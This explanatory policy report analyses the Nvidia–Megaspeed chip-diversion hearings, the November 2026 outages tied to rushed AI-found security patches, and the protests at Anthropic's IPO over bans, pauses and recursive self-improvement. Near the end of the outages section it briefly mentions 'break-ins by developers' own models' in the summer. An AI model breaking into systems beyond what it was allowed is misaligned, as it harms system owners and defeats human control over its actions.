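Nvidia chips found in China were not necessarily smuggled. Washington began restricting high-end chips only in August 2022, and Commerce has since approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, AP reports. These include Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not its best. Chinese developers also remotely use American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott calls this a workaround, but it does not require moving chips into China.

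### Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips

The most specific public allegation against Megaspeed comes from a Bloomberg News report, also published by The Straits Times. It said that Blackwell processors, which require US permission to ship to China, had turned up in a Chinese data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. If the report is right, someone broke the rules, but those ties don't establish who moved the chips or who knew about it.

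Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations when buying servers, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia went on to another destination. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore" and passed through it only on paper on their way to other countries. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so it could clear Megaspeed of false declarations without settling whether the company broke US law.

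Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that the firm had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, so unopened boxes were not suspicious in themselves. But Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

Huang's denial that Megaspeed diverted chips is weak evidence. In his prepared statement to the House, he wrote that it had not done so "to the best of my knowledge". Under questioning that day, he did not know or recall whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries. Two days later, he told senators that Nvidia was still investigating affiliates of Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

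The blacklisting means that the government now considers the risk of diversion serious enough to restrict trade with the company. It doesn't settle the matter, either, because blacklisting requires less evidence than a criminal conviction.

### What Nvidia knew

Huang told both chambers that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. But "knowledge" under US export rules is broader than belief. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is happening, and investigators can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A company that declined to look closely could truthfully say it had not believed its customer was smuggling and still be found to have known under the rules.

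When they released the transcript, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, described Huang's attitude to national security as "willful blindness". They have not shown that he met the legal standard for willful blindness.

Nvidia has some good points in its defense. It says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025, although the firm was not on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Nvidia also had not received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports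 that the department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but as a witness.

Nvidia had an informal warning. Any compliance department would have understood from the May 2025 request for sales records that the government was interested in Megaspeed. The block followed within weeks, which suggests that Nvidia understood this.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions behind closed doors on 2 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he said that in October 2025 he ordered a block on sales, but Nvidia and the government both date the order to June. Teter may have been describing a later, wider block, since he also mentioned a Megaspeed subsidiary called Speedmatrix. If October is correct, Nvidia kept selling for about four months after federal agents inspected its customer.

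Even after the earlier date, Megaspeed might have been able to keep buying servers from Nvidia's equipment manufacturers, which distribute its products to customers in Southeast Asia. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told these manufacturers about the sales block. He also said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

Huang and Teter disagreed about who was responsible. Huang repeatedly said that Teter handled export compliance and customer checks. Lawmakers summarized Huang's position as "the buck stopped with him", meaning Teter, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar complained that Teter in turn shifted responsibility to subordinates, and that the two men had contradicted each other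 on chip diversion, security policies and Chinese military use of Nvidia's chips. *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) also noted apparent contradictions, but relied on the committee's summary because neither transcript was public yet.

The evidence so far suggests weak checks more than knowing participation. Documents could change that, although Huang testified that he routinely deletes his messages.

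The day before the House interview, Nvidia said it would hire three compliance and security officers reporting to Huang and require some AI data centers abroad to verify where their chips are. It has a tool for this called Fleet Intelligence, but Huang conceded to senators that some customers and countries may refuse it. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him about companies that rent out Nvidia's computing power, Huang replied that their users were hard to identify because they were "not my customers".

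### Whether Chinese intelligence targeted Huang

The claim that Alice Huang worked for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, comes from unnamed US officials. Public Trust Tracker cites a New York Times account of a highly classified memo, drafted under Secretary of State Marco Rubio before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, which warned that Huang was "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The memo remains secret, so nobody outside government can judge the strength of its evidence.

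Beijing denies the claim, and the Justice Department has made no public finding about Alice Huang. Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her sensitive information.

His testimony nevertheless showed that an intelligence service would have had an opportunity. He and Alice Huang were in "sporadic" contact from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. He did not report the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, and he could not recall whether he currently held a US security clearance, which would have required him to disclose such contacts. He also took his own phone and laptop to China, whereas Teter, according to Moolenaar, borrowed separate devices for such trips.

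The committee's two accounts of the testimony about those devices differ. The majority wrote in its 1 December summary that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to them at least once. Three days later, in its guide to the transcript, it wrote only that she "could have had access". The weaker version is safer to rely on, because an opportunity to copy files does not show that she copied them.

The main link between the affair and the smuggling case is a 2025 meeting. Teter testified that Huang, Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was happening, and he then contacted US officials. Asked whether Huang had wanted this done as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Teter was unhappy about Huang's reinstatement, partly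 because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

Huang had not disclosed his personal connection, so his own lawyer could not rule out that it was why he wanted to know about the investigation into a major customer. An executive without such a connection might also have wanted to know. In May 2026, while Huang was in Beijing, Alice Huang asked a group of Nvidia employees for a government affairs job in China but did not get it.

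### The Commerce Department's conduct

The 2025 contacts between Nvidia and Commerce also raised questions about the government. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Teter emailed BIS investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet. Hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work and the case went to the Justice Department.

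Teter's testimony confirms part of this account. He said he told Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue" and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. They replied that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual." On this evidence, Nvidia's lawyer used a high-level contact to ask about a case involving his company's customer, and career staff turned him down.

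Some reports linked Commerce's pause of the case to Nvidia's approach, while others, such as EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), attributed it to a request from the Justice Department. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) says the departments' joint statement was meant to answer claims that Commerce had dropped or delayed the investigation. According to the departments, prosecutors took over after the inspection in June 2025 as the case advanced.

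Prosecutors often take over an export case once it becomes criminal, so the official version is plausible. But the joint statement gives no date for the transfer and does not mention Teter or Kessler, so it doesn't rule out that Nvidia's approach affected the timing. No public evidence shows that Kessler told anyone to drop the case, and his "by the book" instruction suggests he didn't, unless he gave it because he knew the emails might become public.

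Commerce's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to defend. The department suspected the firm in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, but the government did not blacklist it until late November 2026, some 17 months after the inspection and about four weeks after the first report on Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, saying that "Commerce has the pen". Trump defended Lutnick but said he "might have delayed it". The inspection had already alerted suspects, which undercuts the possible defense that a public listing would have done so during a criminal investigation.

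The delay also affects Nvidia's liability. Gioino points out that if the government suspected Megaspeed for two years without formally warning Nvidia, Huang's defense becomes easier and Lutnick's position harder. After the House interview, Scott ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, and asked for every "is informed" letter BIS had issued since January 2025. Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

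Teter also raised a question about Commerce's handling of sales that the government had approved. He testified that around early 2026, Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. He said he passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between US agencies. The committee's majority described this as Chinese companies helping to write American security rules. Regulators often consult affected businesses, but it is unusual to let buyers comment on conditions designed to guard against them, particularly when the Pentagon has linked some approved buyers to the Chinese military. The committee's summary does not indicate whether the government accepted any of the edits.

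Commerce's main defense is its enforcement record. In the joint statement, it cited the 17 defendants and an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration. Those figures suggest the department does pursue smugglers, but they don't explain what happened with Megaspeed. Lutnick will face questions about Megaspeed on 17 December, and the Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily.

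### Republicans who broke with Trump

By the time Huang testified, Trump had said that the government had found nothing unlawful in Huang's conduct. Trump had also helped him get his job back and talked about a pardon. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, a Republican on the Banking Committee, said that Trump's assurances to Nvidia's board "by no means" closed the matter, and that he still wanted to know whether anyone had broken the law.

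The other Republicans wanted different things:

- Scott wanted Nvidia and Commerce to preserve their records, and promised to establish "who knew what and when they knew it".
- Pete Ricketts of Nebraska called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members over Huang's departure and return. He told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say."
- Katie Britt of Alabama attacked Nvidia's sales policy. She called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable".
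- Mast and Moolenaar wanted Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year.

John Kennedy of Louisiana found it hard to believe that an affair with an executive whose firm bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had not made Huang suspicious. Citing Teter's interview, Moolenaar also complained that Nvidia had allegedly made a secret agreement with Beijing not to move critical technology to the United States. He said Nvidia did so to win approval for buying Mellanox, a networking company.

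The parties found it unusually easy to agree on the subject. Many Republicans who oppose regulating American AI companies already supported keeping advanced chips from China, so they could criticize Nvidia without changing their views on AI. Democrats could agree with them and also blame the administration. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security. Meeks asked why it had not warned Nvidia or rejected applications to sell H200s. Democrats also questioned Huang about the $25 million he gave toward Trump's White House ballroom.

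Republicans mostly directed their anger at Huang, Nvidia and Lutnick rather than at Trump, who had pressed for the reinstatement. The White House said its policy had always been to keep the most advanced chips from "Chinese shell companies", so Republicans could demand stricter enforcement without openly opposing Trump's stated policy. The administration was also divided. Bessent had criticized Lutnick, and an unnamed official told Semafor it was "pretty disappointing" that people were playing down serious issues.

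### What Congress did before the new majority arrived

The scandal, not the election, gave Republican committee chairs a reason to investigate Nvidia while the president was defending Huang, its chief executive. Within a month of the vote, they had questioned Huang under oath, published his testimony and threatened a member of Trump's cabinet with a subpoena. Democrats will take over the committees in January and inherit the sworn transcript and preservation demands when they begin their own inquiries.

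The scandal also put time pressure on chip legislation. The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would add controls on chip exports, have bipartisan support, and Mast and Moolenaar want export control legislation passed while Republicans still control Congress. Scott told the hearing that members of both parties had been raising concerns about smuggling and remote access for several months, so Huang's troubles appear to have made an existing complaint urgent.

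None of this required Republicans to support rules for frontier models. At the same hearing, Warren said Americans had spoken in favor of "aggressive action" on AI and promised to fight for it in the next Congress. Scott said the United States was in a race with China that it must not lose or sit out.

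## The November technology outages and the dispute over their cause

On 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, Microsoft's email service stopped working for most of its users. Over the next five days, other failures halted flights across the United States, delayed bank transactions and took down a classified intelligence network. Some people suspected a cyberattack, while others blamed AI.

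Each outage could have been an attack, in which someone deliberately broke into a system or overwhelmed it. It could also have been an ordinary fault, caused by failed equipment or a mistake during routine work. Or staff could have broken something while rushing to close a security hole before an attacker could use it. The right policy depends on the cause. Attacks call for finding and deterring the attackers, and ordinary faults call for newer equipment and better backups. If hurried repairs were to blame, operators need safer ways to test and install them. AI rules might help if an attack used AI or if AI had set off a rush of repairs, but they would not help with ordinary faults such as a broken router.

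The public evidence points to accidents rather than an attack. The hurried-repair explanation fits the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) fairly well but fits the Microsoft failure and the halt to flights poorly.

### Six outages in six days

Most of the figures below come from Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) and Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*, which compares news coverage of the week. The length of the Microsoft outage comes from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarizes Microsoft's final report.

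| Outage | Date | Length | Effect | Operator's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365, mainly email | 12–13 November | 23 hours 50 minutes | Up to 450 million users | A hidden defect in its own software |
| Nationwide halt to flights | 13 November | About 4.5 hours | More than 12,000 cancellations | A faulty router |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Unclear | Delayed transactions, with effects at other banks and on the payment network Zelle | A software bug in hardware at its own sites |
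| United Airlines | 16 November | 30 minutes | Fewer than 150 flights | A technical problem |
| Apple | 17 November | Unclear | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| NSA classified network | 17 November | Unclear | Staff who exchange classified information | "Temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" |

The 450 million figure is probably the total number of people who use Microsoft's email service, not a count of those who lost access. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Its severity varied by region and by how people connected. Chats and meetings in Microsoft Teams kept working for most people, and the problems there were mostly with features that rely on email.

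The halt to flights was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A router at a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) site in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted aircraft communications and radar data. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the router failed during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that more than 4,000 planes landed without incident after the halt began (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

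### What officials said in public

Three senior officials took questions about the outages on 18 November, at the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the government had not seen "an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said the bureau had worked on the incidents from the first day and found no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Mullin said he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries had nothing to do with the outages. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) describes the testimony in detail.

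Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in the Philippines that there was "zero evidence" connecting the Microsoft, flight and banking failures to each other or to hackers, criminals or a foreign government. He said each incident had its own cause.

Not everyone accepted this. Senator Josh Hawley said that if it was all coincidence, "it's like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, wrote that the events were "not a coincidence" and that AI was making it easy for hackers to attack many customers.

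The cluster of outages is less remarkable than it looks, because reporters were watching for more after failures hit Microsoft's email and the country's flights on consecutive days. A 30-minute problem at United that affected fewer than 150 flights would have attracted much less attention in another month.

Microsoft's engineers traced its outage to a specific code change and restored service by reversing it, which would be hard to explain if an attacker had caused the failure. Companies have reasons to deny being hacked, and the evidence against an attack is weaker for the other five outages, whose operators have released less detail.

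The administration had also weakened its own credibility. Duffy and Mullin had each given varying explanations for the halt to flights. Mullin had said on television that AI may have been responsible, citing conversations with unnamed technology executives. When a reporter in Manila asked President Trump whether he was concerned, he replied, "It's life." Meanwhile, Costco reported that customers were buying more water, generators and batteries.

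### What banks and the NSA reportedly said in private

Wall Street executives and the NSA gave members of Congress a more specific explanation, according to a report by Jeff Stein in The Washington Sun, summarized in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for security flaws. The models were finding serious flaws so quickly that staff tried to install many fixes at once, which temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Staff felt they had to hurry because attackers have similar tools.

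The sourcing for these conversations is thin. Stein relied on three unnamed people familiar with the private talks, and The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified the report. Other coverage repeated the same three people's account, so it adds little corroboration. Tangermann (2026) presented the account as an admission in the headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but explained in the article that the problem was updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks. Banks and the NSA would also have a motive to favor this explanation, since breaking a system while rushing to protect it sounds better than breaking it through carelessness.

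The evidence for the surge in repairs itself is stronger. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. Tech Times UK's *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff* (2026) reported that the bank hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help fix flaws found by AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote that AI was exposing flaws across a huge number of systems "at unprecedented speed".

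*AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reports that industry specialists interviewed by Reuters also thought the outages might be linked to how fast companies were changing their software in response to such discoveries. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) similarly attributes some of the system failures to repairs for flaws that AI had uncovered. These accounts make the explanation plausible in general, but they don't confirm what anyone told Congress.

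### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the Washington Sun's central claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had all given different explanations. It also finds no proof that officials were more candid in private than in public.

Crosscheck is right that the report's broad claim goes beyond the evidence, but it overstates the contradiction. Installing a security fix is often part of scheduled maintenance, so the NSA's statement is compatible with a repair that went wrong. On television on 17 November, Clayton attributed the NSA outage to fixes for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said that systems taken offline for upgrades were not coming back as expected.

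Clayton also made part of the private argument in public, telling the committee that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing" and that more powerful computing was the reason. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials at the hearing tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. Their public account put less emphasis on haste and on AI.

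Rubio's claim that the incidents were unrelated is harder to reconcile with the private account, though that depends on what "related" means. Several organizations could have broken their own systems in the same week because all of them were under pressure to install repairs quickly. The outages would then have separate immediate causes, as Rubio said, but the shared pressure would still matter for policy.

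The disagreement is about individual outages. Stein's sources reportedly gave one explanation for the week's failures as a group, but some of the operators' own explanations don't fit it.

### How a repair can break a working system

A patch is a change to software that is already in use. Other programs may depend on exactly how the old version behaved, sometimes including the behavior that made it insecure. Installing the patch often requires a restart, and a machine that has run for years may not start again properly. While some machines are offline, the rest must handle more work.

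Engineers test patches before installing them, but a test system is usually smaller and simpler than the real one. Microsoft's failure is a good example. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains the company's preliminary report, which gave this sequence:

1. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. The lab had tested it on less powerful machines with different traffic, and found no problem.
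2. The fix worked for more than three months. Under heavy load, however, it could make newer servers with many processor cores freeze.
3. By 12 November, nearly 14% of server capacity was out of action. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system also moved Teams traffic onto the email gateways.
4. When US business traffic peaked, servers began to freeze. A safety system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours.
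5. Waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as engineers restarted it. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help, because the faulty change was months old.

Engineers began restoring the earlier code 15 hours after the outage started. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but in its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The company said its systems could normally have handled the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the daily peak together, so the underlying defect remained the main cause in both reports.

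A surge in discovered flaws raises the risk of such failures in two ways. First, more repairs mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each repair has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among *n* repairs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair in 1,000 causes a serious failure. The chance of at least one is then about 16% with 170 repairs and about 75% with 1,400. Few organizations need every fix that Microsoft releases, and many fixes arrive in a single package, so these numbers illustrate only how quickly the risk can grow.

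Haste also makes each repair riskier. Prince Kohli, who runs a software testing company, told Deutscher that companies often deploy fixes "without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems". Old equipment adds to the risk. Mullin complained of new technology on top of "really old computer systems", and Clayton said that some government networks combined equipment from several decades. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, expects businesses to keep struggling with aging systems as AI finds more serious flaws.

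Delaying a patch is also risky, because a published patch can help attackers work out where the flaw was and target anyone who hasn't installed it. An operator who spends an extra month testing may avoid an outage but suffer a break-in.

A repair or a mistake can cause a national disruption without AI being involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In January 2023 the FAA halted departures nationwide for 90 minutes after someone accidentally deleted a file. AI may make faulty updates like CrowdStrike's more common.

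### Which outages fit the patching explanation

An outage can be blamed on AI-driven patching only if the change that caused it was a security repair for a flaw that an AI model found, and the repair failed because staff rushed it. No public evidence establishes all of this for any of the six outages.

The NSA outage comes closest to fitting this explanation. Clayton publicly tied it to security fixes, and it is the only one of the six outages for which a named official identified a particular flaw. It is unclear whether an AI model found the PHP flaw and whether the agency skipped its usual tests. Apple's outage could also fit, because the company blamed an internal update, but updates can also add features or fix ordinary bugs.

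Microsoft's failure involved a single repair rather than many installed in one week, and it is unclear whether that July fix addressed a security flaw. Haste may have contributed to the weak testing, but more weeks of testing on the same lab machines would probably not have revealed a defect that appeared only on larger machines.

The halt to flights looks like an ordinary equipment fault. Nothing in Duffy's explanation suggests that staff were working on the router because of a security problem, though they might have been. JPMorgan's explanation, a "software bug", is too vague to classify, because a bug can come from a recent repair or have been there for years, and United's is even vaguer.

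The claim that AI-driven patching caused the outages is therefore unproven for the week as a whole, and probably wrong about the flight disruptions. It remains a reasonable explanation for the NSA outage and a credible warning that such patching may cause outages more often.

### What lawmakers asked for

Lawmakers mostly wanted information. *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers* (Saul, 2026) reported Hawley's request on the day of the hearing. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries also asked the administration for a briefing, saying it was unclear whether the cause was infrastructure or "some malignant activity". Warner said there was no indication of an attack or a coordinated effort, and focused on how quickly AI was finding flaws.

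Hawley backed a data center moratorium the day before Microsoft's email failed, so his interest in restricting the AI industry predates the outages. But the outages gave him and Jeffries, who disagree about most things, the same reason to question the administration.

Mullin made the most concrete proposal at the hearing. He said the administration would hold a call with companies about voluntarily notifying customers before a major upgrade so that customers could prepare. "We're not pressuring the industry to do it," he said, and he presented the idea mainly as a way to reduce public fear.

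Advance notice of risky system changes could help people prepare. An airline could schedule extra staff before work on an air traffic network, and a bank's customers could make urgent payments a day early. Notice would also make it easier to tell an accident from an attack, because people would know whether a system was being changed when it failed.

But notice wouldn't have prevented the largest outage. Microsoft installed the faulty change in July, and a warning then wouldn't have helped someone who lost their email in November. Attackers can also learn about a security flaw from a detailed repair notice before anyone has fixed it, so companies would have to give the time of the work and the services it might affect without describing the flaw.

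### Whether an AI bill would help

The three frontier bills deal mainly with companies that build AI models. The outages happened at organizations that run email, banking and air traffic systems, and those organizations decide how to test and install repairs. A regulator that can block a dangerous model has no obvious way to make the FAA replace a router or to make Microsoft test on larger servers.

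The bills could still affect how quickly software flaws are discovered. If a new model were exceptionally good at finding them, a regulator could delay its general release while software makers used it to repair their products. The June executive order already offers a voluntary version of this delay, lasting up to 30 days.

A delay of that length would probably help only a little. Bank of America brought in its contractors in the spring, and Microsoft was still fixing record numbers of flaws in October. A US regulator also couldn't stop attackers from using models that are already available or that foreign companies develop. Delaying a model without letting defenders use it first could even leave flaws unfixed for longer.

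The summer's break-ins by developers' own models are a stronger justification for the frontier bills than the November outages, because rules on testing and controlling models directly address such break-ins. The evidence on the outages suggests at most that people broke systems while repairing flaws that AI had helped them find.

A new House bill also cites the speed of AI bug hunting, according to Stanciuc. That is closer to the problem, but slowing the search for bugs would be a poor remedy if attackers kept looking for them. A more useful law would require operators of essential services to install major changes on a few machines first, test them under realistic loads and keep a quick way to reverse them. It could also require operators to report publicly which change caused a serious outage and whether that change was a security repair. Microsoft's 15-page final report lets outsiders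 check much of the company's explanation, but Congress has much less information about the outages at JPMorgan and the FAA.

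## The protests at Anthropic's stock market debut and the bills for bans and pauses

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, two days after the NSA and Apple outages. Protesters gathered outside the exchange in New York and at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Some wanted the government to stop parts of AI development altogether, as several members of Congress had already proposed.

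A law can restrict AI through regulation, a pause or a ban, though news reports tend to call any strict proposal a ban. Regulation lets companies keep building AI if they meet conditions, such as passing a test before release. A pause, or moratorium, stops an activity until a certain date or event. A ban stops it with no planned end. A proposal's name can be misleading, since a "ban" that ends once the government has written safety rules is really a pause. A pause could also last for decades if it ends only when Congress passes a law.

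| Demand or proposal | Source | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze AI development | New York protesters | Pause, with no stated end |
| No bailout for AI companies | New York protesters | None of the three (a limit on public spending) |
| Ban recursive self-improvement | San Francisco protesters | Ban |
| Ban AI, and Anthropic | San Francisco protesters | Ban |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March | Pause on construction |
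| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar, September | Mainly a ban, with a pause and then regulation for other advanced AI |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna, planned in September | Pause |
| "Skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement | Casar, November | Pause, as Casar describes it |
| The three frontier bills | Various members, autumn | Regulation |

### The largest share sale on record

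Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The $1.5 trillion in the headline of Malen (2026), in *Photos*, matches the valuation at the offer price.

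Nine days earlier, Anthropic had planned to raise at most $64.4 billion. The larger sale suggests that few investors expected Congress to ban the company's main products soon, because a serious chance of a ban would have lowered what they were willing to pay.

The shares were volatile afterwards. *Anthropic stock slides with rest of market after big-ticker IPO* (Schroppe, 2026) described a fall within days of the debut, while the market was still reacting to the midterms and Jensen Huang's resignation. Fortune reported that the price dropped below $83 within a week but was about 45% above $83 by 4 December.

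### Pensions, war and climate in New York

Pak (2026), in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*, estimates that several dozen people rallied outside the Nasdaq building. Pak, a photographer who was at the scene and acknowledges having personal feelings about Anthropic, reports that four protesters then sat down in front of the entrance and police arrested them. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, also reports at least four arrests.

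The protesters came from existing campaigns, most of which were not founded to oppose AI. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists climate groups, the AIDS activists of ACT UP, the local Democratic Socialists of America and New York Communities for Change, among others. The groups had different complaints. ACT UP's Brandon Cuicchi objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI, and Kenny Moll of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, talked about the environment and surveillance.

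The organizers' main argument was financial. Many pension and retirement accounts hold index funds, which buy the shares in a market index even if a manager thinks they are overpriced. Stop Funding Billionaires, one of the groups, argued that Anthropic's early investors could sell at a high price while workers' savings stayed in the funds and took any later losses. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style".

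If a fund had 2% of its money in Anthropic and the shares lost half their value, its savers would lose 1%. The protesters feared a much wider collapse, in which Nvidia, Microsoft and other large holdings would fall at the same time. The share price since the debut doesn't show whether they are right, because Inniss placed the crash five or ten years away.

Speakers also blamed Anthropic for the US military's use of AI in Iran. Pak said Aber Kawas, a newly elected New York state senator, spoke about the company's AI and the schoolchildren killed in the first strike of the war. The military used Claude during the war, but it is unclear what role, if any, Claude played in that strike. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know.

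One arrested protester said the demands were to "freeze reckless AI development" and not to bail out large technology companies when the bubble bursts. A freeze would be a pause, but the protester did not define "reckless" or say what would end the freeze. Refusing a bailout would not stop anyone from building AI, but it might make investors more careful about funding it.

### Recursive self-improvement in San Francisco

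More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who gave a speech. By early afternoon the crowd was much smaller. Police arrested four people for blocking the doors, among them Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI. A police lieutenant said officers would give the four tickets and court dates and then release them, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) in the local news site Mission Local.

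The protesters' most specific demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better AI systems with little or no human direction. According to Malen, they also called for bans on AI in general and on Anthropic.

People fear RSI because progress could speed up with each generation. Suppose it takes 12 months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations take six months, then three, and so on, so the total stays under 24 months however many generations there are. Real development would run into limits on chips, electricity and the time experiments take, so this exact pattern is unrealistic. But even a few much shorter generations could leave regulators testing models that are already out of date.

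The two protests shared some concerns. At the San Francisco protest, KQED heard worries about an AI bubble. In New York, Bryce Rogers of Resisting Automated Disempowerment had read a recent assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and praised a New York state law on AI safety. Rogers called for regulation and transparency, while signs at the event read "Freeze AI".

Still, no single law would satisfy both groups of protesters. A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which models build their successors, would not reduce pension funds' exposure to Anthropic's shares or stop the military from using Claude, and a law protecting pensions would not restrict RSI.

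Anthropic itself had warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pho describes this danger as part of the selling point in the company's paperwork. Anthropic also had a legal reason to include the warning, because US securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and a company that leaves one out may be sued.

### The statement against Anthropic

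The day before the debut, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organizers also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

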